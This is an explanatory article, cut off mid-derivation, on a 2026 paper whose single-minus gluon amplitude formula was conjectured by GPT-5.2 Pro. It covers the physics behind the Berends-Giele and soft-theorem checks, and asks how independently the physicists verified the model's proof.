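# Checking GPT-5.2's gluon amplitude formula with Berends-Giele recursion and soft theorems

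## The formula and the physics needed to check it

Gluons are the particles that carry the strong nuclear force, which binds quarks into protons and neutrons. Physicists use scattering amplitudes to describe how gluons collide or decay. An amplitude is a number that depends on the momentum and spin state of every incoming and outgoing particle, and its squared magnitude gives the probability of the process. When one gluon has negative helicity (one of its two possible spin states) and all the others have positive helicity, the textbook value of the amplitude at the lowest order of approximation is zero.

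*Single-minus gluon tree amplitudes are nonzero* (Guevara, Lupsasca and colleagues, 2026) identifies a special alignment of the momenta for which the single-minus amplitude does not vanish. It also gives a short formula for one case, the decay of a single minus-helicity gluon into any number of plus-helicity gluons. GPT-5.2 Pro, a language model from OpenAI, conjectured the formula, and the paper supports it with two established tests. The first uses the Berends-Giele recursion, a 1988 method for building large amplitudes out of smaller ones. The second uses Weinberg's soft theorem, which gives the form an amplitude takes as the energy of one particle goes to zero.

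### Helicity, tree diagrams and colour order

A gluon has no mass, so its spin can point only along its direction of motion (positive helicity) or against it (negative helicity). A superscript + or − on the gluon's number shows its helicity. By convention, amplitude calculations treat every gluon as outgoing and reverse the momentum and helicity label of any incoming one, as described in *A brief introduction to modern amplitude methods* (Dixon, 2013). Conservation of momentum then means that all n momenta add to zero.

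The amplitude is the sum of all Feynman diagrams that have the right external gluons. A diagram is a drawing of lines that meet at vertices, and each piece of it stands for a factor in a product. A vertex where three gluons meet contributes one power of momentum, a vertex where four meet contributes none, and an internal line with momentum p contributes a propagator, 1/p². Diagrams without closed loops are called trees. Their sum, the tree-level amplitude, is the leading term when the force is weak, and the new result concerns this term. Diagrams with loops add corrections, which physicists have known since the 1990s are generally nonzero for single-minus amplitudes.

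Gluons also carry colour, the charge of the strong force. The full tree amplitude is a sum over the different cyclic orders of the gluons, where each term is a colour factor multiplied by a colour-ordered amplitude that depends only on momenta and helicities. This separation keeps colour out of the calculations below. The colour-ordered amplitude for the order 1, 2, …, n includes only the diagrams that can be drawn flat on a page with the gluons in that order around the edge. In Dixon's five-gluon example, it can become singular when the combined momentum of two neighbouring gluons, such as 1 and 2, has zero square, but not when that of two non-neighbouring gluons, such as 1 and 3, does. Fixing the order reduces the number of diagrams, but there are still 3 for four gluons, 10 for five, 38 for six and 154 for seven.

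### Two spinors and two brackets

Take a gluon with energy E and momentum components p_x, p_y and p_z, and put them into a two-by-two matrix with the rows

(E + p_z, p_x − i p_y) and (p_x + i p_y, E − p_z).

The determinant is E² − p_x² − p_y² − p_z², the square of the four-momentum, which is zero for a massless particle. A nonzero two-by-two matrix with zero determinant is a column times a row, so the momentum of gluon i factors into two spinors, λ_i and λ̃_i, with two components each.

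Two gluons i and j then have two natural products. The angle bracket ⟨ij⟩ is the determinant formed from λ_i and λ_j, and the square bracket [ij] is the determinant formed from λ̃_i and λ̃_j, both up to a sign convention. A bracket changes sign when i and j trade places, and it vanishes exactly when the two spinors are proportional. In the conventions of Guevara and colleagues the two brackets multiply to a familiar quantity:

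(p_i + p_j)² = ⟨ij⟩[ij].

Spinors also describe a gluon's spin state, which enters a diagram through a polarisation vector ε. For a plus-helicity gluon k, this vector is √2 times the product of λ̃_k and a reference spinor r, divided by ⟨rk⟩. For the minus-helicity gluon 1, it is √2 times the product of λ_1 and a reference spinor of the other type, s̃, divided by [s1]. The choice of r and s̃ is free, because changing either one only shifts ε by a multiple of the gluon's own momentum, which leaves the amplitude unchanged. A good choice can eliminate most of the calculation, and here it seems to make the whole amplitude vanish.

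### Why the textbook answer is zero

An amplitude is a number, so every polarisation vector in a diagram must form a dot product with either a momentum or another polarisation vector. Momenta in the numerator come only from cubic vertices, and a tree diagram with n gluons has at most n − 2 of those. Since there are n polarisation vectors, every term of every diagram must contain at least one dot product between two of them.

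If all the plus-helicity gluons share the same reference spinor r, the dot product of any two of their polarisation vectors contains ⟨rr⟩, which is zero. The dot product of the minus-helicity vector with any of the others contains ⟨1r⟩, which is also zero if r = λ_1. With this choice, all n polarisation vectors are orthogonal to one another. Every term then contains at least one zero factor, so the tree amplitude is zero for any n ≥ 4.

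The argument can fail because the polarisation vector of a plus-helicity gluon k has ⟨rk⟩ in its denominator, which becomes ⟨1k⟩ when r = λ_1. For momenta in general position, ⟨1k⟩ is nonzero and the argument is sound. If ⟨1k⟩ = 0 for even one gluon k, its polarisation vector is infinite, so the choice r = λ_1 is not available and the proof fails. Guevara and colleagues add, by an induction they do not spell out, that the amplitude can be nonzero only where all the angle brackets vanish together. *Single-minus graviton tree amplitudes are nonzero*, a follow-up from March 2026, finds that graviton polarisations become singular in the same way, so the same gap exists for gravity.

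So the textbook statement needs a qualifier. OpenAI's announcement, *GPT‑5.2 derives a new result in theoretical physics* (2026), calls the old conclusion too strong because it assumes the momenta have no special alignment. Mazzucchelli's *Positive Singularities and Volumes in Scattering Amplitudes* (2026) reports that Edward Witten had already conjectured in 2004 that single-minus amplitudes are nonzero only on a lower-dimensional set of momenta.

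A gap in the proof that the amplitude is zero doesn't prove that it is nonzero, but the smallest case makes a nonzero answer plausible. The standard three-gluon single-minus amplitude is nonzero, and it contains the factors δ(⟨12⟩) and δ(⟨13⟩), which confine it to kinematics where the angle brackets vanish.

### Klein space and the half-collinear regime

For real momenta in ordinary spacetime, the angle brackets cannot all vanish unless the square brackets do too. For such momenta, the matrix above equals its own conjugate transpose, which forces λ̃_i to be the complex conjugate of λ_i up to a sign. The two brackets are therefore also conjugates, with [ij] = ⟨ij⟩* in Dixon's conventions. If all the angle brackets are zero, the gluons are exactly parallel, all the square brackets are zero too, and the amplitude has nothing left to depend on. *Amplitudes in self-dual (higher-spin) theories*,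 an April 2026 paper on a simplified gauge theory with the same single-minus trees, therefore keeps the value zero for real momenta in ordinary spacetime.

Klein space is flat spacetime with two time dimensions and two space dimensions. To get there, we replace i p_y in the matrix with a real number q. The rows become (E + p_z, p_x − q) and (p_x + q, E − p_z), and the determinant becomes E² + q² − p_x² − p_z², with two plus signs and two minus signs. Every entry of the matrix is now real. The matrix still factors into a column and a row, but these are now independent real spinors, so all the λ_i can point the same way while each λ̃_i points in any direction.

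This is the half-collinear regime, where ⟨ij⟩ = 0 for every pair, with no such condition on [ij]. It is called half-collinear because the gluons are parallel in one of their two spinors. The regime also exists for complex momenta, and Guevara and colleagues believe the amplitudes carry over, though they have not worked this out. No laboratory can produce a gluon in Klein space, so the formula predicts nothing that a collider could measure directly. It could still be useful, because the three-gluon amplitude cannot be realized with real momenta in ordinary spacetime either, and physicists routinely use it to build larger amplitudes that can.

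A single-minus tree amplitude is zero for nearly all momenta but nonzero on a thin set. Brandhuber, Pichini and colleagues (2026) explain this in *$\mathcal{N}=4$ single-minus superamplitudes and dual superconformal symmetry* by splitting tree amplitudes into two parts. The rational part is the ordinary function of brackets found in textbooks. The other part consists of terms with delta functions, which are infinitely narrow spikes of finite area. Other gluon amplitudes in Klein space have both parts, but people normally ignore the delta-function terms because the rational part covers the generic momenta they care about. The rational part of a single-minus amplitude is exactly zero, so only the delta-function terms remain.

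They arise from the propagators. When all the λ_i are proportional, any sum of the gluons' momenta also has zero square, so every internal line of every diagram has p² = 0 and every propagator 1/p² is at its pole. The iε prescription, a small imaginary term in the denominator, then determines what each pole contributes.

### Frequencies, slopes and the stripped amplitude

The calculation becomes concrete in a particular frame. Guevara and colleagues rescale the spinors so that

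λ_i = (1, z_i) and λ̃_i = ω_i (1, z̃_i).

The angle bracket is then ⟨ij⟩ = z_i − z_j, and the half-collinear regime is the set of momenta for which all the z_i are equal. This leaves two real numbers per gluon, the frequency ω_i and the slope z̃_i. The second name is literal: if one draws λ̃_i as an arrow in the plane, z̃_i is the slope of the arrow. The square brackets are

[ij] = ω_i ω_j (z̃_i − z̃_j).

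Momentum conservation normally amounts to four equations. With all the z_i equal, two of them repeat the other two, and what remains is

ω_1 + ω_2 + … + ω_n = 0 and ω_1 z̃_1 + ω_2 z̃_2 + … + ω_n z̃_n = 0.

Put geometrically, the arrows λ̃_1, …, λ̃_n laid end to end form a closed polygon.

In this frame the complete amplitude is a product of four factors: i^(2−n); the delta functions δ(z_1 − z_2) ⋯ δ(z_1 − z_n), which confine it to the half-collinear regime; a delta function for the two conservation equations; and the stripped amplitude A_1...n. The first three are the same for every configuration of the same n gluons, so only the stripped amplitude varies.

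The stripped amplitude depends on the momenta only through signs. Write sg_ij for the sign of [ij], so that it is +1 or −1. The two smallest cases are

A_123 = sg_12

A_1234 = ½ (sg_12 sg_34 + sg_23 sg_41).

Expressions for five or more gluons also contain signs of sums of brackets, such as sg_1,23, the sign of [12] + [13]. The five-gluon expression has 8 terms with up to three signs each, and the six-gluon expression has 32 terms.

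The stripped amplitude depends only on the signs of its brackets. It keeps the same integer value as long as no bracket passes through zero, and it can jump when one does. The surfaces where a bracket changes sign are called walls, and the regions between them are called chambers, so the amplitude has one integer value in each chamber.

### Region R1

The short formula covers a part of the half-collinear regime that Guevara and colleagues call the first region, R1. A configuration belongs to R1 if in some frame gluon 1 has negative frequency and all the others have positive frequency:

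ω_1 < 0 and ω_2, …, ω_n > 0.

Every gluon counts as outgoing, so a negative frequency marks an incoming one, and R1 describes gluon 1 decaying into the other n − 1. R1 requires these signs only in some frame, because with two time dimensions a change of frame can turn a positive frequency into a negative one. All observers agree, however, on whether such a frame exists. It exists exactly when some straight line through the origin has λ̃_1 on one side and all the other arrows on the other.

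For three gluons with nonzero square brackets, the condition always holds, because two arrows that are not parallel fit into one half of the plane, and λ̃_1 is minus their sum. With four or more gluons, it can fail. For example, the arrows (1, 0), (−1, 1) and (−1, −2) surround the origin, so no line through the origin has all three on one side, and a four-gluon configuration with these as λ̃_2, λ̃_3 and λ̃_4 lies outside R1. The decay formula does not apply there, although relabelling the gluons extends it to regions in which a different gluon decays.

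Inside R1 the conservation equations have a convenient reading. Solve them for the slope of gluon 1, and it comes out as the average of the other slopes, with the frequencies as weights:

z̃_1 = (ω_2 z̃_2 + … + ω_n z̃_n) / (ω_2 + … + ω_n).

### The decay formula

The formula that GPT-5.2 Pro conjectured, equation (39) of the paper, is

A_1...n = 2^(2−n) × (sg_23 + sg_12) (sg_34 + sg_1,23) (sg_45 + sg_1,234) ⋯ (sg_n−1,n + sg_1,2...n−1).

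The product has one factor, sg_m,m+1 + sg_1,2...m, for each m from 2 to n − 1. The prefactor 2^(2−n) contributes a ½ to each of these n − 2 factors. A sum of two signs is 2, 0 or −2, so each factor multiplied by its ½ is 1, 0 or −1, and so is the whole product.

In R1, both signs in a factor compare slopes. The first, sg_m,m+1, is +1 if the slope falls from gluon m to gluon m + 1 and −1 if it rises. The second, sg_1,2...m, is +1 if the weighted average slope of gluons 2 to m is above z̃_1, the average over all the decay products, and −1 if it is below. The factor is +1 if both signs are +1, −1 if both are −1, and 0 if they differ. If any factor is 0, the amplitude vanishes.

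The formula is therefore nonzero somewhere for every n. If the slopes fall steadily from gluon 2 to gluon n, the average so far is always too high, so every factor is +1 and the amplitude is 1. If the slopes rise steadily, every factor is −1 and the amplitude is (−1)^n.

A four-gluon example shows the walls. Gluons 2, 3 and 4 each have frequency 1, so ω_1 = −3. The slopes z̃_2 = 0 and z̃_4 = 5 are fixed, while z̃_3 ranges over all real numbers. The slope of gluon 1 is then z̃_1 = (5 + z̃_3)/3.

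| Slope z̃_3 | ½(sg_23 + sg_12) | ½(sg_34 + sg_1,23) | A_1234 |
|---|---|---|---|
| below −5 | +1 | −1 | −1 |
| −5 to 0 | 0 | −1 | 0 |
| 0 to 5 | −1 | −1 | +1 |
| 5 to 10 | −1 | 0 | 0 |
| above 10 | −1 | +1 | −1 |

The four walls are where [12], [23], [34] and [41] vanish, in that order. Momentum conservation makes [12] + [13] equal to [41], so the last wall is also where sg_1,23 flips. The two-term expression for A_1234 given earlier gives the same five values, as it must if the formula is right for four gluons.

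The Parke-Taylor formula of 1986 gives tree amplitudes with two minus-helicity gluons, r and s, as a single term for every n, i⟨rs⟩⁴ / (⟨12⟩⟨23⟩ ⋯ ⟨n1⟩). Berends and Giele soon proved it by recursion. The decay formula similarly compresses a large sum of diagrams, but its factors are signs and it holds only in R1, whereas the Parke-Taylor formula is a smooth function of the momenta and holds for momenta in general.

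The general pattern emerged from Guevara and colleagues' explicit expressions for three, four, five and six gluons. Infinitely many formulas agree with those four cases but differ at seven gluons, where the colour-ordered amplitude has 154 diagrams. A check must determine whether the product equals the sum of the Feynman diagrams for every n and in every chamber of R1.

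## Who did which check, and what is on record

Four physicists and two AI systems worked on that question. Nearly everything known about who did what comes from the physicists and OpenAI. Their accounts agree on the order of events but are vague about who carried out each check, and some of the working is still unpublished.

### From the long expressions to the proof

Andrew Strominger of Harvard, David Skinner of Cambridge and Alfredo Guevara of the Institute for Advanced Study began the project without AI. They suspected that single-minus amplitudes did not always vanish. Guevara worked out a very complicated expression for them, according to Harvard Gazette's *Can a chatbot be a co-author?* (2026), but the group could not simplify it. They tried ChatGPT in spring 2025, and Strominger recalls that "it just fumbled". Latent Space's *Doing Vibe Physics*, a write-up of a podcast interview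 with the fourth physicist, Alex Lupsasca, says the group was stuck for over a year.

Lupsasca, a former student of Strominger's, joined OpenAI in October 2025. He invited Strominger to visit in January 2026 and bring a hard problem, and Strominger chose this one. OpenAI reports that the human authors had worked out the amplitudes for up to six gluons by hand. GPT-5.2 Pro rewrote these as short products valid in R1, reducing the six-gluon expression from 32 terms to four factors. It then extended the pattern to every n to get the decay formula. Lupsasca told Latent Space that ChatGPT had solved the problem before Strominger's plane landed, though it is unclear whether "solved" includes the proof.

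A second system reasoned for about 12 hours, arrived at the same formula and produced a proof. OpenAI describes this system as an "internal scaffolded version" of GPT-5.2, where scaffolding means extra software that organises a model's work. Guevara and colleagues call it "a new internal OpenAI model". The difference matters to anyone who wants to repeat the work, because scaffolding can run on a model the public already has, but outsiders can't use a new internal model.

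The physicists then took about a week to break down the solution, check the calculations by hand and write the paper, according to the Harvard Gazette. The preprint appeared on 12 February 2026, and OpenAI announced it the next day.

The weight of the second system's agreement with the first depends on the second system's prompt, which nobody has published. Anthropic's *LLMs Conjecture, Prove, and Challenge* (2026) states that the second system derived the formula "independently", which goes further than the other accounts. Latent Space reports that the team opened a fresh session but gave it a prompt with context from the earlier work. If that prompt defined R1 or contained the short products for up to six gluons, the second system had the same pattern to extend as the first, and its agreement adds little. This does not affect the proof, which anyone can check without knowing how its author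 found it.

### What the people contributed and what the models contributed

In *On theoretical physics, AI and human creativity*, Krys, who wrote a doctoral thesis on scattering amplitudes, divides the paper's work into three parts. The physicists alone found the loophole in the textbook argument. They produced the short formulas together with GPT-5.2 Pro, which Krys credits with helping to identify R1. Krys attributes the proof to the internal model, but with a question mark, because outsiders cannot tell how much help it had.

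Anthropic, a competitor of OpenAI, gives a similar account. It credits the physicists with the problem, the framework and the half-collinear regime, and GPT-5.2 Pro with the simplification and the conjecture. It also notes that the physicists had a lead from Witten's 2004 work on where single-minus amplitudes can be nonzero and from a paper by Roiban, Spradlin and Volovich that same year.

Latent Space disagrees on one point and credits the model with finding the half-collinear regime. It probably confused that regime with R1, since its footnote describes the regime as one particle decaying into n − 1 others, which is the definition of R1. The expressions the physicists computed by hand also hold only in the half-collinear regime, so the physicists must have known about it before GPT-5.2 Pro simplified anything.

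Krys asked Claude Opus 4.6 to assess the textbook argument with web search turned off, and it found the loophole only when Krys gave it a hint. The experiment was small, with three or four runs of each prompt, and it tested an Anthropic model rather than GPT-5.2. Still, the result fits the view that humans chose where to look.

Both the paper and OpenAI's announcement credit the proof to the internal model and describe the human role as checking. Some press coverage got this wrong, including The Quantum Insider's *AI Scientist Spots What Physicists Missed in Gluon Scattering* (2026), which reports that the human researchers proved the formula.

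### Two descriptions of the checks

Guevara and colleagues write that the solution "was checked by hand using the Berends–Giele recursion". They add that it obeys the soft theorem, cyclicity, the Kleiss-Kuijf relations and U(1) decoupling. OpenAI mentions only the recursion and the soft theorem, and uses the phrase "verified analytically" for the recursion check. An analytic check uses algebra instead of trial numbers, and either a person or a model can do one. "By hand" suggests that people did the check, and according to the announcement's subtitle, the authors verified the formula. Neither text identifies who did any particular check or rules out that a model helped with the soft theorem.

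The identities that OpenAI leaves out all concern the order of the gluons. Cyclicity means that the list can start at any gluon: A_12...n = A_2...n1. U(1) decoupling means that if one gluon moves through every position among the others, the resulting amplitudes add up to zero. For four gluons, this takes only a few lines to check. Moving gluon 1 through the order 2, 3, 4 gives three amplitudes:

A_1234 = ½ (sg_12 sg_34 + sg_23 sg_41)

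A_1342 = ½ (sg_13 sg_42 + sg_34 sg_21)

A_1423 = ½ (sg_14 sg_23 + sg_42 sg_31).

Since sg_21 = −sg_12, the first term of A_1234 cancels the second term of A_1342. The other four terms cancel in pairs in the same way, so the sum is zero for any momenta. With more gluons, the formula also involves the signs of sums of brackets, which makes the cancellation harder to see.

The Kleiss-Kuijf relations are a larger family of such sums, which contains U(1) decoupling as a special case. The only example that Guevara and colleagues write out is

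A_12345 + A_12354 + A_12435 + A_14235 = 0.

This is itself a U(1) identity, because gluon 4 moves through every position in the fixed order 1, 2, 3, 5. The paper reports relations that go beyond U(1) decoupling but gives no example of them.

Cyclicity is a weaker test of the decay formula than its place in the paper's list suggests. Guevara and colleagues use cyclicity to extend the formula beyond R1, a step they call trivial, so the extended formula is bound to pass. Cyclicity is a real test only of the recursion's general solution, which covers the whole half-collinear regime and which they also checked.

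### What is in print and what is deferred

The paper makes separate claims about the general solution and the decay formula, and more of the working has been published for some claims than for others.

| Check | General solution | Decay formula | In OpenAI's announcement? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Berends-Giele recursion | derivation in print | proof in print, as a sketch | yes |
| Soft theorem | result only | result only, with a remark on difficulty | yes |
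| Cyclicity | result only | true by construction | no |
| Reflection (reversing the order) | result only | result only | no |
| U(1) decoupling | result only | result only | no |
| Kleiss-Kuijf relations | result only | result only | no |

The derivation of the recursion takes up most of two appendices. It starts from a known recursion for self-dual Yang-Mills theory, a simplified gauge theory. Guevara and colleagues cite earlier work to support the claim that this matches the full theory when all the on-shell gluons have positive helicity. They summarize the last step to the final formula with the phrase "after some algebra".

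The proof for every n has three steps, which Guevara and colleagues say they "briefly sketch". They include all three, but the first relies on a "weighted-variance identity" that they do not write out. Krys found the proof as a whole just about understandable with serious effort, but names this step as the one that remained unclear.

Nobody has published the internal model's own version of the proof. OpenAI calls it a "formal proof", which often means that a computer program has checked the proof line by line. Neither the announcement nor the paper mentions such a program, and the printed proof is ordinary algebra written for human readers.

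Guevara and colleagues report only the result of their consistency checks on the general solution. They write that they verified all five properties "by explicit calculation" and that the details "will appear elsewhere". They do not state how many gluons the calculation covered, or whether it was an argument for every n. They also report that the decay formula satisfies all the constraints, and that the soft theorem is easy to check for the last gluon and takes more work for any other gluon except the first. They omit these calculations too, but the decay formula is short enough for readers to do them. The general solution is much longer, so readers have to rely much more on the authors' word.

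The deferred details do not seem to have appeared since, and they are still postponed in the paper's revised text. The same group's *Single-minus graviton tree amplitudes are nonzero* adapts the three-step proof to gravity, where the gluon identities do not apply directly because gravitons carry no colour. In a prompt that Krys quotes, the physicists told the model to replace the colour identities and the soft theorem with permutation symmetry and two graviton soft theorems. In the February paper, the group also promised a supersymmetric version of the amplitudes, and a different group, Brandhuber and colleagues, published one in March.

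Other papers have since tested the February results with new calculations. *Amplitudes in self-dual (higher-spin) theories* reproduces some of the amplitudes by another method, and Guevara (2026), in *Gluons and Knots*, reports further tests. These calculations can support the formula, but they do not show what the authors calculated in February.

OpenAI announced in February that the authors were submitting the paper for publication. Six months later, *The facts on quantum self-dual Einstein gravity and self-dual Yang-Mills theory* (2026) cited it only by preprint number, though it gave journal details for many older works. As of early December 2026, there is no sign of a journal version or an erratum.

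### How independent the human check was

The human check was probably a check of the model's proof, and there is no evidence of a second derivation. In the paper, the proof and the recursion check are the same argument. Guevara and colleagues write in their introduction that they verify the guess for all n "directly via the Berends-Giele recursion", and they do this in the section containing the three-step proof. The Harvard Gazette's account that the group spent a week breaking down the solution also supports this reading. So does Lupsasca's account, reported by Latent Space, that the model used a technique unknown to the authors, because they could hardly have reached the same argument independently beforehand.

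Checking someone else's proof is still a serious test, because if every step is valid, the conclusion holds whether a person or a model wrote it. But readers who follow an argument tend to accept its starting point and can miss the same gap its author missed. A separate derivation would give some protection against that.

Two parts of the evidence depend less on the model's proof. The hand calculations for three to six gluons came before the conjecture. They can expose a mistake in the simplification, but not in the extension to seven or more gluons. The soft theorem does not use the three-step proof.

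The people who did the checking also had ties to OpenAI. Lupsasca and Kevin Weil, the fifth author, work there, and according to the acknowledgments, the company hosted Strominger while the group completed the project. Two physicists who are not authors, Nima Arkani-Hamed and Nathaniel Craig, praise the work in OpenAI's announcement. Craig calls it "clearly journal-level research", but neither says he recomputed the formula.

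OpenAI has not released the prompts and outputs for the gluon paper, so Krys could not tell whether the internal model worked for 12 hours without interruption or needed guidance along the way, or even what kind of system it was.

OpenAI was more open about the graviton paper. OpenAI's *Extending single-minus amplitudes to gravitons* (2026) reports that checking and writing up took much of the time between the two papers, and it links to a transcript of the initial exchange. The transcript (OpenAI, 2026) is 110 pages long and begins with the full source text of the gluon paper. Most of the later prompts are short, and some are just "go ahead". Krys notes that the transcript leaves out the summaries of the model's reasoning and does not show what the internal model contributed. Even with these omissions, a similar transcript for the gluon paper would show what context the internal model received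 and how much the physicists changed its proof before publishing it.

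## Setting up the Berends-Giele recursion for one minus gluon

Frits Berends and Walter Giele developed their recursion at Leiden in the 1980s, when adding up Feynman diagrams was becoming impractical, according to Giele's doctoral thesis, *Properties and Calculations of Multi Parton Processes* (1989). The first five-gluon calculation, in 1980, combined 25 diagrams, counting all colour orders together. A cubic vertex has six terms, so a diagram with three cubic vertices has 6³ = 216 terms, and its square has 46,656. Giele thought it was obviously impossible to reach six gluons this way. The recursion works for any number of gluons, which the proof of the Parke-Taylor formula required. The thesis also derives rules for soft gluons from the recursion, so the two checks of the decay formula draw on related physics.

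### Currents with one off-shell leg

A gluon is on-shell if its momentum satisfies p² = 0, as it must for a real particle. Lines inside a diagram don't have to satisfy this condition, and those that don't are called off-shell. The building block of the Berends-Giele recursion is the current, which is the sum of all colour-ordered tree diagrams with gluons 1, 2, …, m on-shell and one other leg off-shell. The off-shell leg carries the total momentum P = p_1 + … + p_m.

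In his lectures *Calculating Scattering Amplitudes Efficiently*, Dixon derives the recursion by following the off-shell leg into the diagram until it reaches a vertex. The line splits into two branches at a cubic vertex and three at a quartic vertex. Because the gluons have a fixed order, each branch ends in a run of neighbouring gluons, such as 1, 2, 3 on one side and 4, 5 on the other. The sum of all possible diagrams for a branch is a current with fewer gluons. The current for m gluons is therefore a propagator multiplied by a sum over all the ways to cut the list 1, 2, …, m into two or three runs, where each term is a vertex factor times the currents of the runs. The recursion starts from the current of a single gluon, which is its polarisation vector.

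Every diagram has exactly one first vertex, so it corresponds to only one way of cutting the list. The recursion therefore includes every diagram once and computes the exact Feynman diagram sum in a different order.

*A comparison of efficient methods for the computation of Born gluon amplitudes* obtains the n-gluon amplitude from the current for n − 1 gluons by multiplying by P² to remove the off-shell leg's propagator, taking the dot product with the polarisation vector of gluon n, and setting P² = 0. Only this final result has a physical meaning. The currents depend on the arbitrary reference spinors, as *Berends-Giele currents for higher derivative gauge theories* (2026) points out, so they can't be checked against a measurable quantity.

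The method saves work because the same small current appears in many larger ones, as *Comparing efficient computation methods for massless QCD tree amplitudes* (2012) also notes. For example, the current for gluons 2 and 3 appears in the currents for 1, 2, 3 and for 2, 3, 4, but is calculated only once. A colour-ordered amplitude with ten gluons has 12,925 diagrams, which the recursion replaces with 330 products of smaller currents. In general, the number of diagrams grows exponentially with n, while the computation the recursion needs grows only as a power of n, according to *All-Multiplicity Amplitudes with Massive Scalars*.

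The same currents also solve the classical field equations. When two waves enter a nonlinear equation, their product acts as a source for a third wave with the combined momentum, which then interacts with other waves to produce more. In *Perturbiner methods in scattering amplitudes*, Lipinski Jusinskas (2026) credits Rosly and Selivanov with recognising, about a decade after Berends and Giele, that the strengths of these secondary waves are the currents. This is why Guevara and colleagues can describe the recursion they use as essentially an equation of motion.

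### One minus gluon leaves one kind of vertex

The recursion gets much simpler when all the on-shell gluons have positive helicity and the off-shell leg belongs to the minus gluon. *The facts on quantum self-dual Einstein gravity and self-dual Yang-Mills theory* explains why with a counting argument.

The argument uses light-cone gauge, in which every propagator has a plus end and a minus end. The theory then has three vertices, with legs (++−), (−−+) and (++−−). Suppose a tree has N external minus legs, and attach a new vertex with k minus legs. The connecting propagator uses up one plus leg and one minus leg, so the new tree has N + k − 1 external minus legs. Since every vertex has at least one minus leg, attaching a vertex never lowers this number, and a tree with one external minus leg can't contain a vertex with k = 2. It can contain only (++−), which is also the only vertex in self-dual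 Yang-Mills theory, so the two theories have identical tree diagrams for one minus gluon.

In the frame where λ_i = (1, z_i), the polarisation factors become 1 and each current reduces to a single function F. Write z_ij for z_i − z_j, which equals ⟨ij⟩. For two groups of gluons, let a square bracket with a comma stand for the sum over pairs with one gluon from each group, so that [12, 3] = [13] + [23]. The recursion, equation (B2) of the paper, is then

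F(1…m) = 1/(P² + iε) × Σ_j [1…j, j+1…m] F(1…j) F(j+1…m),

where j runs from 1 to m − 1 and F of a single gluon is 1. There are no quartic vertices, so a seven-gluon amplitude has only 42 diagrams in this form, compared with 154 in the general colour-ordered rules.

### Why the ordinary solution gives zero

First ignore the iε. For two gluons, P² = z_12 [12], so

F(12) = [12] / (z_12 [12]) = 1/z_12.

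For three gluons, the list can break after gluon 1 or after gluon 2:

F(123) = (1/P²) × ([1, 23]/z_23 + [12, 3]/z_12).

Over a common denominator, the numerator is z_12 ([12] + [13]) + z_23 ([13] + [23]). Since z_12 + z_23 = z_13, this equals z_12 [12] + z_13 [13] + z_23 [23], which is P². This cancels the propagator, so F(123) = 1/(z_12 z_23).

The same thing happens for every m. Each difference z_ij is a sum of steps between neighbours, so P² always splits up as

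P² = Σ_r z_r,r+1 [1…r, r+1…m].

*Single-minus graviton tree amplitudes are nonzero* proves a more general version of this identity, which the gluon paper uses without writing it out. With its help, induction gives

F(1…m) = 1 / (z_12 z_23 ⋯ z_m−1,m).

This is the denominator of the Parke-Taylor formula with the chain left open at one end.

The amplitude is the limit of P² times the current as P² goes to zero. No term in the current grows as 1/P², so the amplitude is zero. This reproduces the textbook answer without any argument about polarisation vectors. Guarini (2026) used the same method in *On amplitudes in Chiral Higher Spin Gravity*, solving the recursion for an extension of self-dual Yang-Mills theory and concluding that all its tree amplitudes with more than three particles vanish.

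The three-gluon amplitude can be nonzero. The current is 1/z_12, and multiplying it by P² = z_12 [12] gives [12], which doesn't have to vanish when z_12 does. With more gluons the product is P²/(z_12 z_23 ⋯), whose numerator and denominator are both zero in the half-collinear regime. The ordinary solution is undefined there because it omits the iε, which we need to determine the amplitude.

### What the iε adds

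To see what happens at a pole, multiply the top and bottom of 1/(x + iε) by x − iε:

1/(x + iε) = x/(x² + ε²) − iε/(x² + ε²).

As ε shrinks, the first term approaches 1/x everywhere except at x = 0, and its large positive and negative values on either side of that point cancel when integrated. This limit is the principal value, PV(1/x), which means that any integral across the pole leaves out a vanishingly small symmetric interval around it. The second term contains ε/(x² + ε²), a spike of height 1/ε and width of order ε. The area under the spike is π for every ε, so it tends to πδ(x).

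Which multiple depends on a convention. Guevara and colleagues normalise their delta functions so that ∫ δ(x) dx = 2π, and an area of π is then half a delta function:

1/(x + iε) = PV(1/x) − (i/2) δ(x).

In most textbooks the delta function has area 1, so the last term becomes −iπ δ(x). Mixing the two conventions would introduce an extra factor of 2π for every delta function, and with n gluons there are many.

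Applied to the two-gluon current, this formula shows where the signs in the amplitude come from. Keeping the iε gives

F(12) = [12] / (z_12 [12] + iε) = 1/(z_12 + iε sg_12).

Dividing by [12] rescales ε, which makes no difference because ε goes to zero, but a negative [12] also reverses the sign in front of ε. The delta-function term of F(12) is therefore −(i/2) sg_12 δ(z_12). The current now depends on the square brackets only through their signs, and only where z_12 = 0.

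At generic momenta every z_ij is nonzero, so all the delta functions vanish and the ordinary solution is correct. In the half-collinear regime, ε has to stay nonzero until all the diagrams are added together. Setting ε = 0 at generic momenta and only then moving to the half-collinear regime wrongly gives zero there too. *Self-Dual Yang-Mills in AdS4* (2026) has an example from a different calculation, in which a four-gluon quantity vanishes for generic momenta but gives A_1234 in the half-collinear regime with the standard Feynman prescription, +iε in every propagator. Klein space allows other prescriptions, but the paper doesn't use them.

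### The master identity

With more than two gluons, several propagators reach their poles together. Guevara and colleagues handle this with what they call a master identity. Its two-term case concerns two real variables, b_1 and b_2, and two nonzero constants, a_1 and a_2:

[a_1/(b_2 + iε) + a_2/(b_1 + iε)] δ(a_1 b_1 + a_2 b_2) = −(i/2) (sg a_1 + sg a_2) δ(b_1) δ(b_2).

We can't drop the iε when proving this identity, because the right-hand side is supported only at b_1 = b_2 = 0. Without the iε, the two fractions add up to (a_1 b_1 + a_2 b_2)/(b_1 b_2). The delta function sets the numerator to zero, but the fraction is undefined at b_1 = b_2 = 0.

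A safer proof uses the fact that the delta function restricts b_1 and b_2 to a line. Points on this line have the form b_1 = a_2 t and b_2 = −a_1 t for some real number t. The two terms become

−1/(t − iε sg a_1) and 1/(t + iε sg a_2).

If a_1 and a_2 have opposite signs, these terms cancel. If both are positive, the sum is 1/(t + iε) − 1/(t − iε). The principal values cancel and the delta functions add up to −i δ(t). If both are negative, the sum is +i δ(t). The expression −(i/2)(sg a_1 + sg a_2) δ(t) covers all these cases. A point is on the line with t = 0 exactly when b_1 = b_2 = 0. The Jacobian of this change of variables is 1, so the product of the delta functions is δ(b_1) δ(b_2).

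The identity for N variables has the same structure:

δ(a_1 b_1 + … + a_N b_N) × Σ_i a_i / Π_j≠i (b_j + iε) = i^(1−N) × s × δ(b_1) ⋯ δ(b_N).

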